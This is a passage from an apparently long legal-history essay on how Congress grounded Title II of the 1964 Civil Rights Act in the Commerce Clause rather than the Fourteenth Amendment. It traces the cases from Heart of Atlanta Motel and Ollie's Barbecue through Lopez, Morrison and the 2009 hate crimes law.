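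The *Griffin v. Maryland Supplemental Brief Amicus Curiae*, filed in one of the remaining cases, made a broader argument from history. It traced segregation from slavery through the Jim Crow laws and described it as a caste system that states and private citizens had built together. On this view, a state that had helped create the custom could not treat an owner who followed it as making a purely private choice. The argument fits the history of the South after 1883 well, but it is harder to apply to a restaurant in a state that had never required segregation, and Congress wanted a law for the whole country.

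The Court came closest to answering the question in *Bell v. Maryland*, which concerned students convicted after a sit-in at a Baltimore restaurant. Three justices thought a state could enforce its trespass law for an owner who discriminated, three thought it could not, and the rest avoided the issue. The Court sent the case back because Maryland and Baltimore had since banned such discrimination. It ruled on June 22, 1964, three days after the Senate passed the Civil Rights Act.

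A separate question was whether Congress had to accept the Court's idea of state action. *Section 5's Forgotten Years* (Schmidt 2018) shows that many lawmakers, scholars and judges of the time believed Congress could read the amendment more broadly than courts did. In 1966 six justices agreed that the state action limit did not bind Congress in the same way when it used the enforcement power. Gunther's preferred basis might have succeeded if the Court had considered it then. But nobody drafting a bill in 1963 could count on those votes, and the Court has since firmly rejected that view.

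### Committees and compromises

The choice of power also affected which Senate committee would handle the bill. Civil rights bills usually went to the Judiciary Committee, whose chairman, James Eastland of Mississippi, was a determined segregationist. A bill to regulate commerce could go to the Commerce Committee under Warren Magnuson of Washington. The journalist Alistair Cooke explained in July 1963 that the Commerce Committee was handling the bill because the administration hoped to get its law through a "legal loophole" in the Commerce Clause. The committee heard witnesses on the bill, S. 1732, from July 1 to August 2.

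The administration needed Republican votes in the House, and much of the unease about the commerce basis came from Republicans. That October, two Republican staff members negotiated the details of a joint bill with Marshall and Deputy Attorney General Nicholas Katzenbach. *House Clears Bipartisan 1964 Bill, 290-130*, Congressional Quarterly's account of the House debate, reports that the main national business groups stayed out of the fight. It suggests that conservative Republican leaders might have abandoned some of the bill's titles if those groups had opposed parts of it.

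The most important change to the constitutional basis came on the House floor on February 5, 1964. The committee's version of the state action provision covered discrimination that a state "required, fostered, or encouraged", and any discrimination under color of "custom or usage". Critics said this would turn nearly all private discrimination into state action. Charles Goodell, a New York Republican, proposed that a custom should count only if officials fostered, required or enforced it. Willis then persuaded the House to remove "fostered". The administration's original finding had treated state toleration of discrimination as enough, but after these amendments officials had to require or enforce the custom.

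The bill's managers accepted both amendments, which Justice Department officials reportedly thought would not affect enforcement. That view makes sense if the department expected to rely on the Commerce Clause in most cases.

The managers fought much harder over the commerce tests. Willis wanted to cover only hotels that predominantly served interstate travelers, and lost 93 to 165. George Meader of Michigan wanted to limit the title to hotels, restaurants and gas stations beside, or advertised beside, interstate or primary highways. Opponents replied that this would cover only 7 percent of the country's roads, and the House rejected it 68 to 153. Either amendment would have tied the law more closely to interstate travel but left most local segregation alone.

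In the Senate, Southern Democrats held up the bill until June 10, when 71 senators voted to end debate, four more than necessary. The Senate kept the commerce basis and voted 63 to 23 against deleting Title II. It mainly changed enforcement, giving state and local agencies more time to settle complaints and letting the attorney general sue only over a pattern or practice of discrimination. President Lyndon Johnson signed the act on July 2, 1964.

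### Section 201 as enacted

Section 201 gives everyone a right to equal service in a "place of public accommodation", and most of the section defines that phrase. A business is covered if it is one of the listed kinds and either its operations "affect commerce" or state action supports its discrimination. The commerce test depends on the kind of business.

| Kind of business | When its operations affect commerce |
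|---|---|
| Hotels, motels and other lodging for transient guests | Always |
| Restaurants, lunch counters, gas stations and similar businesses | If the business serves interstate travelers or offers to do so, or if a substantial portion of its food, gasoline or other products has moved in commerce |
| Theaters, concert halls, stadiums and similar places | If the business customarily presents films, performers, teams or other entertainment that moves in commerce |
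| Businesses that share premises with a covered business and serve its customers | If the business on the same premises affects commerce |

These tests are jurisdictional elements, which the government has to prove for each business other than a hotel. Congress decided in advance that hotels affect interstate commerce, on the theory that lodging travelers by its nature affects interstate travel.

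The restaurant test became easier to meet as the bill went through Congress. The administration's draft required a restaurant to serve interstate travelers "to a substantial degree". The New Republic's *Civil Rights Act 1963* treated the commerce power as beyond real doubt but raised the concern that the word "substantial" would give segregated businesses a chance to obstruct and delay. The final text covers a restaurant that merely offers to serve interstate travelers, though it kept the word "substantial" in the test for food and other products.

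The state action route applies if a business discriminates under color of a law or ordinance, follows a custom that officials require or enforce, or discriminates because a state or local government requires it in some other way. This route covers only the kinds of business that section 201 lists, as Humphrey explained to the Senate, although Rasor describes it as covering any establishment. Section 202 applies to any establishment, but only where a state or local law or order requires or purports to require the discrimination.

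Humphrey assured the Senate that courts had already recognized each of these three situations as state action. That made this part of the title very safe legally, but Congress was using the enforcement power only against conduct the amendment already forbade. Victims and the attorney general mostly gained a quicker way to get a court order. When the Supreme Court upheld Title II that December, it relied on commerce alone, as *Equal Protection by Law* (2000) notes, although Congress had claimed more than one power.

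Splitting the tests also avoided the problem that had defeated the plaintiff in *Butts*, where a single phrase covered every inn, train and theater. Under Title II, a court could reject the state action test and still enforce the commerce tests, or strike down the test for restaurants and leave the rule for hotels in place.

The remedies were milder than in 1875. A victim could ask a federal court for an injunction but could not collect the $500 allowed in 1875, and an owner faced punishment only for disobeying the court. Rasor noted one stronger provision, which forbids anyone to punish a person for trying to exercise the rights Title II grants. It seemed to give sit-in demonstrators at covered businesses a defense to trespass charges. Congress had thus settled by statute much of what the Court had avoided deciding under the Fourteenth Amendment.

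### What Congress left out

Title II exempts a lodging house with no more than five rooms for rent if the owner lives there. Members of Congress called this the "Mrs. Murphy" clause, after an imaginary widow who takes in boarders. Private clubs are also exempt unless they open their facilities to the customers of a covered business. Section 201 does not list barber shops, beauty parlors, dry cleaners, doctors' offices or most retail stores, so it covers them only if they are connected with a business it does list. Rasor read the section as probably also excluding bowling alleys, skating rinks and swimming pools that had no restaurant, and bars that did not mainly sell food.

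Title II's coverage could be odd. A barbershop in a hotel could not turn away a Black customer if it served the hotel's guests, but a barbershop across the street could. A department store was covered only if it had a lunch counter.

Because Congress relied on the Commerce Clause, the law's coverage depends on facts such as where the food came from and whether a theater showed films from out of state. The commerce basis does not explain most of the gaps in coverage. A department store may well buy more from other states than a diner does, and the administration's original bill covered shops if a substantial portion of their goods had moved in commerce, but the bill no longer included that provision when it reached the House floor. Mrs. Murphy's boarders and those of every similar house would, taken together, affect interstate travel under the reasoning in *Wickard*. Members of Congress exempted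 her because they did not want to tell people whom to admit to their own homes.

The Dodd-Cooper bill would have left different gaps. It would probably have covered many barbers, because states commonly license them, but would have missed a restaurant in a town that issued no licenses. In his December letter, Marshall ruled out that approach for the administration's bill, assuring a senator's office that a business would not come under Title II merely because it paid a state or local license fee.

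## Heart of Atlanta Motel and Ollie's Barbecue before the Supreme Court, 1964

Two Southern businesses that discriminated against Black customers sued almost at once to stop the government from enforcing Title II. The Heart of Atlanta Motel lost in a federal court in Georgia on July 22, 1964, less than three weeks after President Johnson signed the Civil Rights Act. Ollie's Barbecue, a restaurant in Birmingham, won in a federal court in Alabama. The Supreme Court heard both cases on October 5 and ruled unanimously for the government in both on December 14. Nobody argued that Georgia or Alabama had supported the discrimination, so the outcome depended on the commerce power.

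### A motel near two interstates

The government had an easy case against the motel. As the U.S. Supreme Court described it, the motel had 216 rooms near the center of Atlanta and was easy to reach from two interstate highways. It advertised in national magazines and on more than 50 billboards and highway signs in Georgia, took convention business from other states, and drew about 75 percent of its registered guests from outside Georgia. The motel admitted that it turned away Black guests because of their race and that it meant to continue, and it offered no evidence at trial.

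Justice Tom Clark, who wrote the Court's opinions in both cases, relied on testimony from the congressional hearings. Black travelers often had to go long distances to find a room or ask friends to put them up, and a special guidebook listed the places that would take them. The uncertainty of finding a room made travel unpleasant. The Under Secretary of Commerce testified that it also discouraged a substantial part of the Black community from traveling, and the head of the Federal Aviation Agency believed that it hurt air travel. The Under Secretary added that hotels in the North, Midwest and West discriminated too.

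The Court had treated the movement of people between states as commerce since 1849. The trip does not need a commercial purpose, so a family driving from Ohio to a funeral in Florida is in interstate commerce. If discrimination by motels obstructs such trips, Congress may remove the obstruction, even if each motel operates in only one place. Quoting a 1949 decision, Clark wrote that if interstate commerce "feels the pinch, it does not matter how local the operation" that causes it. The motel also could not object that Congress might have dealt with the problem another way, since the choice of a reasonable remedy belongs to Congress.

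### How the Court set aside the 1883 decision

Clark did not overrule the Civil Rights Cases. He called them "inapposite and without precedential value" for Title II, partly because the 1875 act applied to businesses regardless of their connection to interstate commerce, while Title II covered private discrimination only by businesses with such a connection. People and goods also moved between states far more in 1964 than in 1875, so a business once too local for the commerce power might have come within it.

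Clark also argued that the 1883 Court had never really ruled on the commerce power, and his best support came from Justice Bradley's opinion in that case. Bradley had written that his remarks on the limits of congressional power did not apply where Congress had "direct and plenary powers of legislation over the whole subject". He gave interstate commerce as an example and said Congress could regulate "the conduct and transactions of individuals" there. Clark added that the government had not relied on the commerce power in 1883, though Sallie Robinson's lawyers had.

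Because the commerce power was enough to support Title II, the Court declined to say whether the Fourteenth Amendment would also have supported it, which left the state action rule intact. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Heart of Atlanta Motel v. United States* points out that although the Court later expanded its definition of state action, it has never reversed the doctrine. If Congress relied on the enforcement power alone to ban private discrimination, it would still face the state action problem it faced in 1883.

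### The meat at Ollie's Barbecue

The facts in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Katzenbach v. McClung* (1964) were much less helpful to the government. Ollie's Barbecue was a family-owned, 220-seat restaurant specializing in barbecued meat and homemade pies, on a state highway 11 blocks from the nearest interstate. Since opening in 1927, it had refused to serve Black customers in the dining room, though it sold them takeout food. Two-thirds of its 36 employees were Black. The owners did not advertise and said they knew of no interstate travelers among their customers, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's *McClung v. Katzenbach* (1964). The government did not argue that the act covered the restaurant because it served travelers.

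The only remaining basis for covering Ollie's was its food. In the year before the act passed, the restaurant bought about $150,000 worth of food, all of it locally, but $69,683 of that (46 percent) was spent on meat that a local supplier had obtained from outside Alabama. The owners admitted that this satisfied the test in section 201, which covers a restaurant if a substantial portion of its food has moved in commerce. But they argued that Congress had no power to regulate them on that ground.

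The district court agreed with them. It saw no demonstrable connection between where a restaurant's food came from and the effect of its discrimination on commerce. According to the government's appeal papers, the *Katzenbach v. McClung Jurisdictional Statement*, the court also thought that the food had come to rest in Alabama before Ollie's sold it and was therefore beyond federal regulation.

As the district court recognized, buying out-of-state meat links a restaurant to interstate trade but does not prove that turning away Black customers harms that trade. The Supreme Court needed a separate argument for that harm, and Justice Clark found several in the congressional hearings.

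One argument was that restaurants that turned away Black diners had fewer customers, so they sold less food and bought less from their suppliers, some of whom were in other states. The Under Secretary of Commerce had testified that Black people spent less per person in restaurants and theaters where discrimination was common, even after allowing for differences in income. Another argument was that discrimination in restaurants discouraged travel, since, as Clark put it, "one can hardly travel without eating." Witnesses had also said that skilled workers avoided segregated areas, which made companies reluctant to build there, and that unrest over discrimination hurt local business in general.

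Ollie's own purchases were insignificant compared with the national food trade, but Clark relied on *Wickard*, the wheat case, to add up the effects of all the restaurants that discriminated. He said that Congress did not have to wait until the harm to commerce was complete. He considered the cases about goods coming to rest irrelevant because they concerned the states' power to tax and regulate goods, not Congress's power.

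The purchasing argument is weaker than the travel argument. A family that cannot eat at Ollie's will still buy food, perhaps from a grocery store that also buys from other states, so part of the lost trade reappears. The district court had also found that Ollie's would lose a substantial amount of business if it had to serve Black customers. If so, its discrimination may have increased its orders of meat. Clark conceded that there was no direct evidence connecting discriminatory service with the flow of food between states, but thought this was not crucial given the evidence of other effects. His view is reasonable if segregated restaurants are considered as a group. Still, the act covered Ollie's because its meat came from other states, while the best evidence of harm concerned travelers, whom it apparently did not serve.

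### Rational basis review

Rational basis review allowed Clark to accept this evidence without deciding for himself whether segregation reduced interstate trade. Under that test, a court asks whether Congress could reasonably have thought it did. In the motel case, Clark asked whether Congress had "a rational basis" for concluding that segregated motels harmed commerce, and whether it had chosen reasonable means to address the problem. In *McClung*, he wrote that once the Court finds such a basis for a regulatory scheme, "our investigation is at an end."

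The difference matters when the evidence is mixed. Suppose Ollie's had called an economist who persuaded the judge that Black families' spending moved from restaurants to grocery stores. Under rational basis review, that testimony would not have been enough, because the owners would have had to show that no reasonable legislator could believe otherwise.

The test also explains why the lack of formal findings did not matter. The committees had removed the administration's findings about commerce, and the Senate's final version came out of informal conferences that produced no report. The restaurant pointed out that Congress had written findings into earlier wage and labor relations laws. Clark replied that findings were unnecessary because the hearings contained the evidence. Testimony can show as well as a preamble can that Congress had a reasonable basis for its judgment, so findings would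 mainly have saved the justices from searching through the hearings.

The owners of Ollie's also complained that the act gave a restaurant no chance to prove that its own discrimination had no effect on commerce. Clark compared the act to the wage law that the Court upheld in *Darby*. Congress had decided that low wages in a whole class of businesses harmed commerce, and an employer could not avoid the law by showing that his own wages did no harm. Similarly, a trial court applying Title II had to decide only whether the restaurant met the test in section 201.

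The Court later applied the test to even smaller effects. Justia's *The Commerce Clause as a Source of National Police Power* describes a case about federal rules to protect prime farmland from strip mining. The trial court thought the effect on commerce was trivial because mining disturbed only 0.006 percent of the nation's prime farmland each year. The Supreme Court disagreed and said a court could reject a congressional finding of an effect on commerce only if the finding clearly had no rational basis.

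McGoldrick (1999), in *Katzenbach v. McClung*, argues that the Court went wrong in the 1964 decision. Before it, he says, Congress could regulate anything that crossed a state line and local activity that substantially affected interstate commerce, but the Court itself had to find that effect. Afterward, the Court asked only whether Congress could conceivably believe the effect existed. McGoldrick considers this the wrong test for a government of limited powers because the Court largely stops enforcing the limits.

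He overstates how new this was, since the Court had already deferred to Congress in much the same way in *Darby*. Clark also wrote that a statement by Congress that an activity affects commerce "does not preclude further examination by this Court." But he gave no example of a commerce law that would fail that examination, and the Court did not strike down a commerce law regulating private conduct until *Lopez* in 1995.

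### The owner's rights

The motel also argued that Title II violated its Fifth Amendment rights, an objection that does not depend on which power Congress used. It claimed a liberty to choose its customers and said the government was taking its property without compensation.

Clark noted that 32 states already had similar rules, some about eighty years old, and that no one had shown him a successful challenge to any of them. He also found support in the 1883 decision, where Bradley had plainly seen nothing unconstitutional in state laws requiring innkeepers to accept travelers. Clark doubted that the motel would lose money in the long run, but said this did not matter because a regulation can be valid even if it costs some businesses more than others. He briefly rejected the compensation claim, citing earlier cases.

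The motel's last argument was that having to rent rooms to Black guests was involuntary servitude, which the Thirteenth Amendment forbids. The government, which had used the same amendment on behalf of Black travelers in 1882, called the argument "entirely frivolous". Clark answered that state laws on public accommodations codified the common law rule for innkeepers. That rule was much older than the amendment, and he found it hard to believe that the amendment was meant to abolish it.

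### Black, Douglas and Goldberg

Three justices wrote separate opinions covering both cases, which FindLaw reproduces. Hugo Black was the most concerned about limits on congressional power. He agreed that Congress could regulate both businesses, relying partly on the Necessary and Proper Clause, which he thought let Congress reach local activities that burden interstate trade. But he wrote that courts should not accept "every remote, possible, speculative effect on commerce" as a reason to abandon the distinction between local and national matters. He thought Congress might lack power over an isolated lunchroom that sold only to local people and bought almost all its supplies nearby, and Title II did not cover such a place anyway. Black also wrote that whether an activity affects commerce enough is "ultimately a judicial rather than a legislative question", a firmer statement of the Court's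 role than Clark's.

William O. Douglas joined the Court's opinions but would have preferred to rely on the Fourteenth Amendment, partly for practical reasons. Under the commerce test, the parties could go to court over whether a restaurant met the act's definitions or whether a particular customer was an interstate traveler. Douglas wrote that a decision based on the Fourteenth Amendment would have "a more settling effect" and end "obstructionist strategies", because the act would then protect all customers at every kind of business listed in section 201.

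Douglas still had to find state action, and he looked for it in the trespass laws. Section 201 covers discrimination under a custom that state officials enforce. During the House debate, Representative Emanuel Celler, who managed the bill, had defined such a custom as a practice that officials enforced even though no law required it. Douglas concluded that a state would be enforcing the custom of segregation if it used its trespass law to remove Black customers. His reading would have made the state action part of Title II far more important than most of its sponsors seem to have expected. It also depended on the question that had split the Court in *Bell v. Maryland* six months earlier, so he could not count on a majority.

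His worry about litigation was justified. In *Dick Gregory et al., Appellants, v. Joseph Meyer* (1967), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit had to consider where a restaurant in Savannah, Georgia, got its food. The restaurant had annual sales of $70,856, of which about $5,000 came from out-of-state coffee and tea. Two-thirds of its sales were beef products from a packer in Augusta, Georgia, which bought 20 to 30 percent of its cattle in South Carolina. Out-of-state cattle, coffee and tea therefore accounted for roughly a fifth to a quarter of sales, not counting grits, pickles and waffle mix. The trial judge had found that this did not prove that a substantial portion of the food came from other states.

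Arthur Goldberg agreed that the commerce power was sufficient, but wrote that the act's primary purpose was "the vindication of human dignity and not mere economics." He also thought Congress had based all the provisions at issue on both the commerce power and the Fourteenth Amendment. He argued that Congress later added the state action wording to strengthen the Fourteenth Amendment basis, not to confine it to a few sections.

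The justices disagreed about which powers Congress had used. Clark, Douglas and Goldberg said that Congress had relied on Section 5 of the Fourteenth Amendment as well as the Commerce Clause. Black wrote in a footnote that nobody in these cases contended that it had relied on Section 5. This difference became important to Black five years later.

### Hot dog buns at Lake Nixon

In *Daniel v. Paul* (1969), the Supreme Court applied Title II to a place much like the one Black had imagined. Lake Nixon Club was a 232-acre recreation area 12 miles west of Little Rock, Arkansas, with swimming, boating, miniature golf, dancing and a snack bar. Its owners, Euell Paul and his wife, admitted only white people. After Congress passed the act, they began calling it a private club and charging a 25-cent "membership" fee, but they routinely gave membership cards to white visitors. About 100,000 white visitors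 came each season. Paul said white customers would stop coming if he let Black people swim there. The trial and appeals courts agreed that the club was not really private but held that Title II did not cover it.

Justice William Brennan, writing for the Supreme Court, first considered the club's snack bar, which sold hot dogs and hamburgers on buns, soft drinks and milk. The trial judge had noted that the main ingredients of the bread came from other states, and that some ingredients of the soft drinks probably did. Brennan therefore counted three of the four items as containing out-of-state ingredients, and concluded that a substantial portion of the food had moved in interstate commerce. He also held that the club offered to serve interstate travelers, because it advertised on local radio, in a magazine for hotel guests and in a newspaper at an Air Force base. He wrote that it would be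 unrealistic to assume that none of the 100,000 visitors was from another state. Under section 201, if a snack bar is covered, so is the whole business that contains it, so the club had to desegregate its lake as well.

Brennan reached the same result on a second ground, reading "place of entertainment" to include places where people take part in an activity as well as those where they watch one. The club leased 15 paddle boats from an Oklahoma company, and its juke box and records came from outside Arkansas, so its entertainment had moved in commerce too. Under this reading, the act covered many of the pools and rinks that Rasor had expected it to leave out.

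Black dissented. He said that he could have accepted the result if Congress had based the act on Section 5, but Congress had tied its protection to commerce, so the plaintiffs had to prove a connection to commerce. He found no evidence that a traveler had visited Lake Nixon, which lay on country roads miles from any major highway. Paul had testified that, as far as he knew, none had. The lower courts had not found that a substantial portion of the food came from other states, and the appeals court had said that the milk came from Arkansas farms and that local firms made thousands of paddle boats like Lake Nixon's every year. Black thought the decision would give the federal government control over "every little remote country place of recreation" in the United States. He quoted his 1964 warning about the isolated lunchroom.

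Black's argument was stronger on the evidence about the food. "Probably" is a weak basis for a finding about soft drinks, and some out-of-state flour in a bun does not obviously make the meal a substantial interstate product. Brennan's argument was stronger about the visitors, since a business that advertises to hotel guests and air force personnel is inviting people from other states. The dispute was about what Title II covered, not how far Congress could go. But when a court reads a commerce test this generously, few businesses fall outside it, and the test does little to separate local matters from national ones.

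Kloster argues that *Heart of Atlanta* was closely tied to travel, and that Congress's power to extend public accommodations law to wedding photographers or bakers whose work is unrelated to interstate travel is therefore doubtful. He contrasts a Black family with nowhere to sleep at two in the morning with a couple choosing among bakeries weeks before a wedding. His reading is fair to the motel case but harder to reconcile with Ollie's, where the Court applied the law without any evidence that the restaurant served travelers, or with Lake Nixon, where the out-of-state origin of bread ingredients counted toward coverage. Kloster concedes that a court might uphold such a law for a cake made with ingredients from other states, but he doubts that such an incidental connection is enough.

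### A moral wrong treated as a trade problem

Cooper and Gunther had disliked basing a law about equality on the commerce power, and some people called that basis "artificial", according to an encyclopedia entry, *Heart of Atlanta Motel v. United States*. When Ollie's sent a Black customer to the takeout counter, it wronged the customer, and the wrong would have been the same if all its meat had come from Alabama.

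Clark acknowledged the law's moral purpose. He quoted the Senate committee's statement about personal dignity and listed earlier commerce laws with moral aims, such as those against gambling and fraud. He wrote that Congress's power came from the burden on commerce, and that Congress kept this power even though it also considered discrimination a moral wrong.

This is a convincing answer to the claim that Title II was invalid. A law against shipping spoiled meat between states does not become unconstitutional because its sponsors care more about preventing illness than about the meat trade. If courts struck down commerce laws because of such motives, Congress could regulate commerce only when it cared little about the people involved. The answer would be weaker if the economic harm were invented, but the evidence of harm was strong, at least for travel.

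The complaint that commerce was a poor fit remains. Under the act, a Black swimmer's right to enter a lake in Arkansas depended on trade in paddle boats and bread. McGoldrick, who strongly supports the act, thinks the Court should have overruled the 1883 decision and upheld the whole law under Section 5 of the Fourteenth Amendment. He calls the commerce holding "dangerous" because it stretched a power that Congress could then use for many other purposes. But if Congress could use Section 5 against private discrimination without state involvement, the Court would have needed a new answer to Bradley's worry that Congress could write the ordinary law of theft and contracts under the same amendment.

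The commerce power also does not require that a law promote equality. The Oxford University Press casebook *American Constitutionalism* asks students whether Congress could use the power to require segregation. Under Clark's account, the power itself would allow this if Congress had a rational basis for thinking that segregation helped trade. The obstacle would be the Fifth Amendment, which the Court held in 1954 bars the federal government from segregating public schools in Washington, D.C.

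## The Violence Against Women Act and the federal hate crimes law

In September 1994 Congress gave victims of violence "motivated by gender" a right to sue their attackers for damages, citing both the commerce power and the Fourteenth Amendment as its authority. The attackers were private people, like the innkeepers of 1883, but most were not running a business when they did the harm, as the owners of Ollie's Barbecue were. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that neither power supported the provision.

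### The four considerations in *Lopez*

Congress presumably expected the Supreme Court to review the Violence Against Women Act as leniently as it had reviewed the Civil Rights Act in 1964. Seven months after Congress passed the law, the Court decided *Lopez*, the case of the student who took a handgun to his San Antonio high school. According to the Court, he was first charged under Texas law, but that case was dismissed the next day, after federal agents brought a federal charge.

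Justice Sandra Day O'Connor (2005), dissenting in a later case about home-grown marijuana, wrote that *Lopez* had rested on four considerations. Having a gun near a school was not an economic activity. The school-zone law had no jurisdictional element and no findings by Congress about the effect on interstate commerce. Such findings are optional, but they can help a court recognize an effect that is not "visible to the naked eye". The fourth consideration was the number of steps between the gun and a loss of trade. The student and the school were both local, and the Supreme Court said it would have to "pile inference upon inference" to uphold the law.

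The Court did not explain how much weight each consideration carried, or whether a law could be upheld if one of them weighed against it. Congress supported the 1994 law with extensive findings, but the law had no jurisdictional element.

### Christy Brzonkala's lawsuit

Christy Brzonkala enrolled at Virginia Tech, a state university, in the fall of 1994. Her complaint, as the Supreme Court summarized it in *United States v. Antonio J. Morrison et al* (2000), alleged that two football players, Antonio Morrison and James Crawford, raped her repeatedly within 30 minutes of meeting her. At a university hearing, Morrison admitted to sexual contact after she had twice told him no. The university suspended him for two semesters but found too little evidence to punish Crawford.

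The university then held a second hearing because it had not circulated its sexual assault policy widely before using it. The committee gave Morrison the same suspension under an older policy, but now described his offense as "using abusive language". The provost set the punishment aside as excessive. Nobody told Brzonkala, who learned from a newspaper that Morrison was coming back and left the university.

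In December 1995 she sued both men under the new law. It required her to prove a violent felony committed because of gender and at least partly out of "animus" toward the victim's gender, but it did not require a criminal prosecution or conviction. The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit thought her complaint met the statute's terms, partly because it described crude remarks that Morrison had made about women. But the full court decided that Congress lacked the power to give her that claim.

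Congress had spent four years on hearings. It had reports on gender bias in state courts from task forces in 21 states, and its committees and conferees had written eight reports. Violent crime against women cost $3 billion a year by one partial estimate, and a later estimate put the social costs of domestic violence at $5 billion to $10 billion a year. Another study found that almost half of rape victims lost their jobs or had to quit. Justice David Souter, who listed much of this evidence in his dissent, conceded that critics might dispute particular figures and methods.

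### The commerce argument

Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the majority, applied the *Lopez* considerations and held that gender-motivated violence is "not, in any sense of the phrase, economic activity". He left open whether Congress could ever regulate noneconomic acts based on their combined effects, but observed that the Court had so far upheld the regulation of local activity only when that activity was economic.

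In his dissent in *US v. Morrison*, Souter replied that Roscoe Filburn's wheat was not commerce in ordinary speech either, since he grew the disputed part for his own farm. In 1942 the Court had looked instead to the effect on the market. Souter also recalled that before 1937 the Court had excluded whole subjects, such as mining and manufacturing, from the commerce power, and had later stopped trying to do so. Justice Stephen Breyer asked whether a mugger engages in economic activity when he robs people for money. He also asked why, if chemicals drift into another state and do the same harm to its trade, it should matter whether they come from factories or from home fireplaces.

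Title II bars restaurants from turning away Black customers, and Congress may add up the effects of all such refusals even though an owner may be acting from prejudice and against his financial interest. Breyer's hardest question was whether Congress could therefore also forbid gender-motivated violence in restaurants and hotels. The majority had a partial answer, since a restaurant that refuses a customer is deciding whom to sell to, while a rapist is not making a decision about a sale. That difference is real, but it does not explain why an equal loss of trade should count in one case and not in the other.

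The law also lacked a jurisdictional element, which weakened the case for upholding it. Rehnquist said that Congress had chosen to cover a "wider, and more purely intrastate, body of violent crime" than such an element would have allowed. Breyer thought Congress could fix this too easily, by re-enacting the law for attacks involving objects that had crossed a state line, as most everyday objects or their parts have. He argued that the limit would then apply at random and do little to protect the states' control over ordinary crime.

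The findings were the law's main strength, but they carried little weight with the Court. Rehnquist adopted Hugo Black's 1964 view that courts, not Congress, finally decide whether an effect on commerce is sufficient. Souter compared the findings with the record behind Title II. In 1964 Congress had relied on reports of what segregation cost particular places and on figures for Black families' spending, and as far as he knew it had never calculated the total national cost. He argued that if that evidence gave Congress a rational basis, the larger record of 1994 plainly did too.

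Rehnquist answered that the findings depended on reasoning the Court had already rejected. Congress had found that violence deters women from traveling, taking jobs and doing business across state lines, and that it raises medical costs and lowers productivity. But murder and other violent crimes have the same effects on a larger scale. The same reasoning would also let Congress regulate marriage and child-rearing, whose combined effect on the economy is large. Congress had excluded divorce, alimony and custody cases from the law, but Rehnquist did not think the limits on Congress's power should depend on its own restraint.

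Souter was right that the Court had changed the test. In *McClung*, Justice Clark ended his inquiry once he found a rational basis, and he accepted a chain of effects that also began with discouraged travelers and lost purchases. Souter thought the 1994 law would have survived at any time between *Wickard* and *Lopez*. Rehnquist's worry is still serious, because neither dissent identified a violent crime that Congress could not reach by collecting enough evidence of its economic cost.

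Souter answered that politics, not courts, should protect the states. In this case, attorneys general from 38 states had urged Congress to pass the remedy. At the Supreme Court, 36 states and Puerto Rico supported Brzonkala, and only one state supported the men she had sued. Souter wrote that the states would be "forced to enjoy the new federalism whether they want it or not". The states' support is awkward for a majority that was defending state authority, though it cannot give Congress a power that the Constitution withholds.

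### Why the Fourteenth Amendment did not help

Brzonkala and the government also relied on Congress's power to enforce the Fourteenth Amendment. Congress had collected evidence that police, prosecutors and judges in many states treated violence against women less seriously than other violence. They investigated too little, questioned the victim's behavior instead of the attacker's, and gave lenient sentences. If the states were denying women equal protection in this way, the argument went, Congress could let victims sue in federal court.

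The state action rule of 1883 was an obstacle to Brzonkala's case, so her side argued that the Court had already abandoned it. They relied on *United States v. Guest* (1966), in which prosecutors had charged private individuals with conspiring to deny Black people equal use of state facilities. Justice William Brennan and two colleagues wrote that the 1883 decision was wrong and that Congress could punish private people under Section 5. Justice Clark, who had written the Title II opinions two years earlier, agreed that Congress had this power in a separate opinion that two others joined, bringing the total to six votes.

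In *U.S. v. Morrison* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected this way of counting. The Court in *Guest* had not needed to decide the question, because it read the indictment as alleging that state agents had taken part. The remarks in the separate opinions were therefore dicta, comments that do not bind later courts. Clark had given his view in two or three sentences without reasons. Rehnquist wrote that such "naked dicta", even added to Brennan's opinion, were not enough to cast doubt on the 1883 decision. His reasoning is hard to fault as a matter of precedent.

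His other defense of the 1883 decision was weaker. He said that presidents from Lincoln to Arthur had appointed every participating justice, so all of them knew the events surrounding the amendment. But Justice Harlan, who dissented, was one of those appointees. The Congress that passed the 1875 act also included members who had voted on the amendment, and they presumably knew those events too.

Brzonkala's side also argued that, even if the state action rule applied, their case met it, because biased state officials had caused the problem that Congress was addressing. Rehnquist found the same complaint in the debates of the 1870s. Senator Sumner had told the Senate that South Carolina already had an equal-rights law like the one he wanted, but that its courts refused to enforce it. On this account, Congress had much the same reason for passing the law that the Court struck down in 1883.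 This account also undercuts the scholars who read Bradley's opinion in that case as leaving Congress free to act wherever states failed to protect people.

### The test from *City of Boerne*

Applying the "congruence and proportionality" test from *City of Boerne v. Flores* (1997), Rehnquist added that the remedy would fail even if state bias could justify some federal law. According to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry *City of Boerne v. Flores*, that dispute began when a parish in Boerne, Texas, wanted to tear down part of its 70-year-old church and build an addition, but the church was in a historic district and the city blocked the plan.

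The church relied on a 1993 federal law that required governments to show a compelling reason for substantially burdening anyone's religious practice. In 1990 the Supreme Court had read the Constitution to require much less. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *City of Boerne v. Flores*, the appeals court thought Congress could protect religious freedom beyond this minimum. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that Section 5 lets Congress remedy violations of constitutional rights but not change what those rights are.

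To decide whether a law remedies violations of the amendment or creates a new right, a court first identifies how states have violated the amendment or are likely to. It then asks whether the law targets those violations and is proportionate to them. To prevent violations that are hard to prove, Congress may forbid somewhat more than the Constitution does, but it may not use a few violations as a reason to rewrite a whole area of state law.

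Rehnquist reasoned that the 1994 remedy applied to the wrong people. If Virginia's officials had mishandled Brzonkala's case out of bias, the law did nothing to them and instead let her seek damages from two students. He contrasted it with laws the Court had upheld, including one that punished a state official for keeping Black citizens off juries and another that stopped New York's election officials from using a literacy test against Puerto Rican voters. He also found the remedy too broad because it applied in every state, although Congress's own findings indicated that the bias did not exist in most of them. The Court had previously upheld federal voting rules that applied only to states with a history of discrimination.

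A law that let women sue police departments for ignoring rape complaints would have fit the test better, but it would not have given Brzonkala damages from the men she accused, which was the purpose of the 1994 remedy. Souter, writing for all four dissenters, would have upheld the 1994 law under the Commerce Clause, so he did not decide whether Section 5 supported it.

### The hate crimes law of 2009

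Congress was much more careful when it passed the Matthew Shepard and James Byrd, Jr. Hate Crimes Prevention Act in 2009. The House committee said it wanted to use the full commerce power while keeping prosecutions from being "mired in constitutional litigation". The act makes it a crime to willfully injure someone because of certain characteristics, usually with a maximum sentence of ten years. It divides the crime into parts that rest on different congressional powers.

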